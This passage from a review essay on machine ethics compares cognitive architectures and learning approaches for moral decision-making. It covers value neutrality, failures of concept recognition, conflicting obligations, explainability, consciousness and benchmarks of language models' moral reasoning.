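As Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe it, this calculation ends when Sheila is in the vehicle, so John's death does not count against the decision if his deadline passes later. The agent therefore loses John partly because it does not look far enough ahead. The dutiful agent has a commitment, but it also looks further ahead by checking whether a detour would still leave time for John, and in the example it saves two people. Utilitarian reasoning does not have to stop so early, and a utilitarian agent that looked equally far ahead might have chosen the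 same route.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that the agents made distinct trade-offs in both experimental conditions. The dutiful agent usually completed its assigned rescue while keeping the benefits of helping others and avoiding hazards. A further experiment could test how much of this result came from its duty to put John first by giving the utilitarian-deontic agent the dutiful agent's look-ahead without that duty.

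This is the problem of bold and cautious agents in a moral setting. A commitment saved the agent thinking time in Tileworld, but here it protects someone who depends on the agent.

### The Delft review

Four of the nine systems in Hajdas's review are the CLARION models, Madl and Franklin's LIDA agent, the DIARC robot and the ARCADIA agent. The other five are as follows:

| System | Aim | What the researchers supplied | What it did | How they tested it |
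|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBICA | Model people | Four social acts, and "moral schemas" that restrain emotion | Chose whether to hit, yield to, greet or ignore others | Compared groups of virtual agents with groups that included people |
| MONE | Model people | Brain-like circuits, hunger and other agents' disapproval | Learned not to eat an apple belonging to someone else | Counted stolen apples over three runs |
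| ACT-R storyteller | Act well | Prepared dialogue and a principle of open-mindedness | Argued for wearing masks, but did not insist when a user reported an allergy | 64 people rated it |
| Soar home robot | Act well | Health data and a way to score actions | Obeyed, partly obeyed or refused requests for food | Checked that it picked the highest score |
| Cogent | Act well | A utilitarian agent and a deontological one | Judged a drone strike that might kill civilians | Inspected the reasoning on a screen |

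The six studies of artificial moral agents each used a different architecture, and they shared no benchmark. Four of them, those using DIARC, LIDA, Soar and ARCADIA, described no formal validation. The researchers either listed actions that would count as success or only presented a simulation. The Soar test could show that the robot found the largest number, but not that the numbers reflected what was best for the family.

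The ACT-R study had the most thorough test of the six. Volunteers rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging the storyteller was, and the storyteller made them more inclined to reconsider their beliefs. Some noticed that its storytelling style did not fit its moral stance. Such ratings measure how ethical an agent seems, which could differ from how ethically it acts.

MONE was the only one of the nine that changed its moral standard through experience. The only wrongdoing it covered was stealing. Hajdas should arguably have excluded it, because he ruled out systems that use neural networks, and MONE, short for MOral Neural Engine, models circuits in the brain.

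Hajdas had ten weeks and worked alone. He used Google's NotebookLM, a language-model tool, to help find relevant passages, and checked its quotations by hand. He searched databases for only three architectures by name, ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, along with the general term "cognitive architecture". The final list omits Iba and Langley's work with ICARUS, so it does not cover the whole field.

Hajdas suggests that the lack of repetition shows how hard these architectures are to learn. It may instead be because researchers tend to use what they have built. Ron Sun and Stan Franklin used their own architectures, and eBICA's creator introduced it in the study that Hajdas reviewed. Hajdas also mentions prior experience as a possible reason.

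Hajdas concludes that cognitive architectures are "conditionally suitable" for modelling moral reasoning, that their main strengths are transparency and explainability, and that they replicate human behaviour well. Of the three studies that modelled people, the CLARION study provides most of the support for the last claim. The eBICA study gave no performance figures, and MONE's creator compared its behaviour with findings about the brain. Hajdas recommends running several architectures on identical moral tasks. The rescue grid could provide such tasks, although all the agents in it so far have used the same planner.

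## What limits them as a basis for moral decision-making in machines?

A cognitive architecture determines how an agent stores and weighs its goals and norms, but not which ones it should have. Even an agent with good values may fail to notice that one applies, or may handle a conflict between two of them badly. Researchers also have no agreed way to test whether an agent has decided well.

### Where the values come from

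Soar would apply a rule for cheating a customer as efficiently as a rule for giving her a refund. The architecture doesn't favor either rule because both are part of the agent's knowledge.

Other decision-making machinery is neutral in the same way. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by David Abel and colleagues. They acknowledge that the example may be a joke. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 points if killing is. If both cases are equally likely, the wrong action earns nothing and asking is free, then baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, killing at once has 1.5, and asking first has 2. Abel and colleagues concluded that the agent can find the sensible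 policy of asking. But the agent will kill three people if the companion says killing is ethical, and by the standard built into the problem, that would be right.

Defenders of artificial moral agents can reply that an agent could learn its norms, as children do. A person's honesty is no less real because her parents taught it to her. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University (Dargasz, 2025), describes a simulated robot that learns this way. The robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot can knock them in by colliding with them. At first it ignores a drowning person, because it has no rule that makes drowning a reason to act. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. The judge can also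 teach it which obligation to put first when two conflict, so nobody has to write down a complete moral theory beforehand.

Someone has to choose the judge. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, which Dargasz admits is in tension with the project's aim. Dargasz would prefer human judges, perhaps including ethicists, and a starting set of reasons that many moral theories accept. Relying on public opinion alone would be a poor choice, on this view, because the robot's norms might then have no justification beyond popularity.

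The comparison with children answers the claim that a machine's values can't count because they came from someone else, but it is a weaker reason to trust the machine. A child hears from many people who disagree and may grow up to reject what her parents taught her, whereas Dargasz's robot learns from one judge and picks up that judge's mistakes too.

### A collapsed man and a parcel

Here is a constructed example of an agent that has reasonable values and still does the wrong thing. A robot gives delivering its parcel a weight of 3 and helping an injured person a weight of 5. Its concept of "injured" requires visible blood. On its way it meets a man who has collapsed:

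| What the robot detects | Goals it compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A man on the ground, with blood | Deliver (3), help (5) | Helps |
| A man on the ground, without blood | Deliver (3) | Delivers the parcel |

In the second case, the agent never forms the goal of helping, so raising that goal's weight from 5 to 5,000, improving the planner, or allowing more time to think would change nothing. ICARUS is especially vulnerable to this kind of failure because each of its goals must be an instance of a defined concept.

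Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, quote the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who says that a robot can't reliably obey an order to avoid harming people unless it understands what counts as harm in different situations.

An engineer could obviously improve the concept. If she added "lying still", the robot would find the collapsed man, but it would also stop for sunbathers. She could go on adding conditions and exceptions, each for a case that somebody had thought of. A more promising change would be to have the robot estimate the probability, *p*, that a person is injured. It would then help whenever

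```
5 * p > 3,   that is, whenever p > 0.6
```

If the robot gave the collapsed man a probability of 0.5, it would pass him, but raising the weight of helping to 10 would lower the threshold to 0.3 and make it stop. Raising the weight works only if the probability estimates are reasonable. If the robot gave people who aren't bleeding a probability close to zero, it would need such a large weight to stop for them that it would stop for almost anyone who sat down.

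In *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011), LIDA's designers suggest instead that the agent could have thousands of codelets searching each situation for morally relevant features. This would make one badly written concept less likely to decide everything, though each codelet still has to look for something in particular.

The robot's fault lies in its knowledge, not its architecture, and people overlook injuries too. But an architecture meant to support moral decisions should make such faults less likely, and if it matches concepts all-or-nothing, the agent cannot register that something might be wrong with the man.

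### Accurate models of mistaken people

An accurate model of human moral judgement will reproduce people's mistakes. Wallach and colleagues cite experiments in which priming or a minor change in the situation altered how people behaved, and a faithful model would be influenced just as easily. They also note the long-standing view among moral philosophers that facts about moral psychology do not determine what anyone ought to do.

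Tests of language models can have a similar flaw. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes several tests that take everyday scenarios from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. A model that matched those users perfectly would show only that it can predict their judgments.

Still, human judgement has some bearing on what is right. Philosophers often reject a theory because it approves of something that nearly everyone finds monstrous, and it is hard to see what they could use instead of such judgements. A model can also help to separate good judgements from bad ones if it explains how people reach them. In MoralDM, for instance, a sacred value makes the program less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. A designer who considers this a mistake could remove that step and keep the rest. But the model doesn't establish whether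 it is a mistake, so she would have to decide that first. Refusing to trade lives may be a principle that people would defend on reflection.

### When two obligations conflict

Designers usually handle conflicts with absolute rules, a fixed order of priority or numerical weights, and each method gives bad answers in some cases.

Dargasz illustrates the trouble with absolute rules with the familiar case of a hidden bomb that will kill thousands, where only torturing a suspect would reveal its location. An agent with an absolute rule against torture lets the bomb go off. Some people would accept that result, but an agent with two absolute rules, such as "rescue anyone who is drowning" and "never push anyone off the bridge", can't decide what to do when it can't obey both.

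A priority order always gives an answer. Dargasz's robot learned to put rescuing first. In one test, every trial began with a person in the water and another person on the bridge, in the robot's way. A collision had a 50 percent chance of pushing the person on the bridge into the water. The results are for 1,000 trials at each setting:

| Chance of drowning at each time step | Rescues in time | People pushed off the bridge |
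|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

At the higher setting, the robot failed at most of its rescues but kept pushing people at about the same rate, because its reasoning ignored the odds. Dargasz defends the priority by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person would survive, but acknowledges that ignoring probabilities is a limitation.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines moral and practical rewards into one weighted sum. In a simpler, fully predictable version of the world, this agent waited for the bridge to clear and then made the rescue. It made a rescue in all 874 episodes that called for one and pushed nobody. In the same version, the reason-based robot completed every rescue it attempted but pushed someone in each of the 44 episodes where its obligations conflicted.

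The weighted agent looks better on these figures, but it had learned facts about one small simulation, such as that there was time to wait. It even went to the spot where a certain person always fell in and stood there until they did. In another test, Dargasz trained it in a world where a person blocked one of two bridges, then moved it to a world where the other bridge was blocked. There it reached its destination in only 477 of 1,000 episodes and pushed people off the bridge 195 times.

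The weights are also odd because they can change even when the moral importance of a drowning person does not. The method calculates the smallest moral weight that guarantees ethical behaviour. This was 0.53 when the robot always started from the same place, but 3.56 when it could start anywhere, because it might then be one step from its destination and have to turn back. Knoks and Slavkovik make a related objection that reward signals allow for only one kind of moral reason. A broken promise and a physical injury both become numbers to add up. ICARUS does slightly better because its numbers belong to separate beliefs, but it also adds them up in the end.

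A designer could combine the methods, perhaps using Langley's suggestion of norms whose importance varies with the circumstances. The robot might then put rescue first only when waiting would be dangerous. No moral theory resolves every conflict to everyone's satisfaction, so it would be unfair to demand that of a program. An agent can therefore be excused for giving a disputed answer to the bomb case, but not for pushing someone into a river when a moment's wait would have saved both people.

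### What would count as success?

Dargasz found no shared benchmarks for artificial moral agents and no clear standard for what such benchmarks should contain. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes the same problem in tests of language models. These tests define moral competence differently, so their conclusions differ.

Experts can even disagree about which moral theory a machine follows. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the theory behind each one, but after several rounds of discussion they still could not agree on four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". Judging whether a machine applies its theory well is presumably harder.

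We have no agreed test of moral competence for people either, but we still appoint judges and nurses. Some tests also need very little theory. Hardly anyone thinks an irrelevant detail should change a moral verdict, so a researcher can add one to a case and check whether the verdict changes. This can reveal a fault even if no one has settled which verdict is right.

Passing the test would be much weaker evidence, because a machine could be consistently wrong. The philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that current tests of AI models do not prove moral competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they are concerned about uses such as deciding who receives an organ transplant. A few well-chosen cases might be enough to test a robot that only carries parcels across a bridge, but not a machine that makes transplant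 decisions.

### Can a readable record justify a decision?

The most common argument for using cognitive architectures for moral decisions in machines is that people can inspect them. Bickley and Torgler expect this to help when a system makes a wrong choice, because people could find out how it reached that choice, correct it and decide who was to blame.

Langley makes the idea more precise by defining three kinds of agency. An agent has *explainable agency* if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has *normative agency* if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has *justified agency* if it follows those norms and also explains its activities in terms of them. To give such explanations, it has to keep a searchable record of the options it considered and why it preferred one, retrieve the part that answers a question, and put that part into words.

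Langley accepts as an explanation only the reasons that produced the decision, not a plausible story the agent makes up afterwards. This favours systems with readable goals and rules over systems that learn an opaque policy from large amounts of data. But readable systems may still not explain their decisions fully. Langley mentions earlier agents for military missions that recorded their decisions and could answer questions about what they would have done in other circumstances, but did not explain why they preferred some activities to others.

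Suppose the robot with the parcel has justified agency in Langley's sense. It would have an accurate and complete record showing that it looked for injured people, found none, and delivered the parcel, but it would still have left the man lying on the ground.

Langley's definition also depends on the norms of the agent's society. An agent in a segregated town could turn away black customers and accurately cite the local norms as its reason. It would meet the definition of justified agency, but that would not make its action right.

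Knoks and Slavkovik explain what is missing by separating two questions. The first is why someone should donate to Doctors Without Borders, and the answer is that people are dying. The second is why that is a reason to donate. A utilitarian would cite the bad consequences of letting people die, and a follower of Kant might cite a failure to respect their dignity. A good record can answer the first question, but answering the second requires a moral theory. A programmer could also store a theory in the agent for it to quote, but that would not show that the theory is true.

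Most people couldn't answer the second question either, and we often accept their reasons anyway. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that "I thought it was the right thing to do" may satisfy us as a person's reason for serving us a vegan lunch, but we expect more from a machine. That seems reasonable as long as we know much less about how a machine will behave in the next case than about how a person will.

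The practical argument for readable records still holds despite these problems. An engineer who learned about the collapsed man could find the faulty concept in minutes. But she would have to hear about him from someone else, because the records include only the goals that the robot weighed, and the relevant goal never arose.

A record of reasoning can also differ from what the agent does. Dargasz's robot came to infer the same obligations as its judge, but separate neural networks turned them into movements. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid pushing people, so it went onto the bridge. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person, who was sometimes the one it had just pushed. Any architecture that hands its decisions to learned motor skills could have this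 problem.

### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

James Moor's four levels of ethical agent, which Tolmeijer and colleagues describe, are a common starting point for this dispute. A factory robot that replaces a worker is an *ethical-impact agent* because its presence affects someone. An autopilot is an *implicit ethical agent* because it is designed for safety but does no moral reasoning. An *explicit ethical agent* uses ethical knowledge to make decisions, as the systems in the previous section do. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements, and so far only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentions.

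Kenneth Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness. He defines a moral agent as one that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Steve Torrance reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that moral agency requires empathy, that empathy requires the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and that only biological organisms can feel anything.

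Wallach and colleagues take Torrance's view seriously, but they deny that every moral challenge calls for empathy. They count any choice influenced by concern for its effects on others as moral, which would include keeping a safe distance from a cyclist. They also think consciousness helps in moral decisions by bringing the most important information to the attention of the whole system, and LIDA's global broadcast is meant to do the same. If it does, LIDA might respond well to the cyclist without feeling anything. Torrance could agree and still say that LIDA is not a moral agent.

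Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of feeling by separating accountability from responsibility. They call an agent *accountable* for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also has the right intentions or other mental states. The robot that left the man on the ground would be accountable but not responsible.

This distinction is useful because it doesn't change the practical work. A very simple machine can injure someone, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, so its designers have reason to reduce the harm it does whether or not they call it a moral agent. The dispute matters more when something has gone wrong. If the robot can't be responsible, the people who built, taught or deployed it may be, and calling it a moral agent should not excuse them.

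Emotion may also matter because an agent that can't recognise fear or pain in a face will miss some situations where it ought to help. Researchers can test whether an agent recognises them without knowing whether it feels anything.

### Explicit norms or learned judgement

Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, wrote that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence, by which he meant the ability to judge situations by principles such as norms and values and to make sound decisions. The claim was debatable, since Iba and Langley had represented moral considerations in ICARUS six years earlier, but it was fair if competence had to extend beyond a prepared demonstration.

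Some artificial agents now have rudimentary moral competence in situations their designers prepared. A robot running on DIARC has refused to take photographs in a bathroom, and simulated rescue agents have weighed an order against a norm and the chance to save someone else. None of these agents has shown that it can handle a moral problem its designers did not anticipate.

That kind of problem motivated the call for explicit moral reasoning. *Moral competency in autonomous agents* argues that designers cannot foresee every way a robot might cause harm, so built-in safety measures will not be enough. But as the requirement for visible blood shows, explicit norms have the same weakness if their concepts cover only foreseen cases.

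Language models have an advantage here because they have learned from text about a huge variety of situations. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models reason about moral dilemmas. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), the test has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 expert-written criteria, each naming something that a good analysis should include. Even the best models missed many of these things, and larger models did not reliably do better.

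Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair. The experts had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended answers, which seldom mention everything relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write lists too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the experts' lists they covered:

| Model | Coverage by the model's list | Score of its open-ended answer |
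|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44 percent of the experts' lists broke the test's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so the models' low scores were partly due to flaws in the test.

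Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier work suggested. The results support this more clearly for recognising what is relevant than for deciding what to do. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, covered more of the experts' lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This may be because even small models know most of the relevant considerations, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or because any long list will cover most criteria. The open-ended answers separate the models much more sharply, and an agent that acts needs to weigh considerations as well as list them.

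There is also evidence that irrelevant details can sway models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar report a finding that incidental emotional context shifted these judgements by more than 30 percent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Most tests also give the model a written description that already includes some of the morally relevant details. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. A sentence saying that a man has collapsed makes the moral problem fairly obvious, but a robot has to recognise the problem from what it sees. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which the best vision-language models were far worse than people at understanding social norms in first-person videos.

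Dargasz's approach has nearly the opposite strengths. Its robot has two obligations, and it would pass the collapsed man until a judge taught it a new rule and someone gave it a way to detect when the rule applied. After that, its reasoning would handle his case the same way every time, however sad or cheerful the surroundings, and an engineer could see which obligation it had put first. A language model wouldn't have to be taught the rule if the description mentioned him, but its stated reasons might be the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Langley rejects.

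A designer could try to combine a language model that identifies the morally relevant facts with an explicit set of priorities for deciding between the obligations that follow. The robot could then help a man without visible blood even though no programmer had defined his condition. But it would still depend on the language model to identify him, and an irrelevant detail that changed the model's description could change the robot's decision even though its priorities stayed the same.
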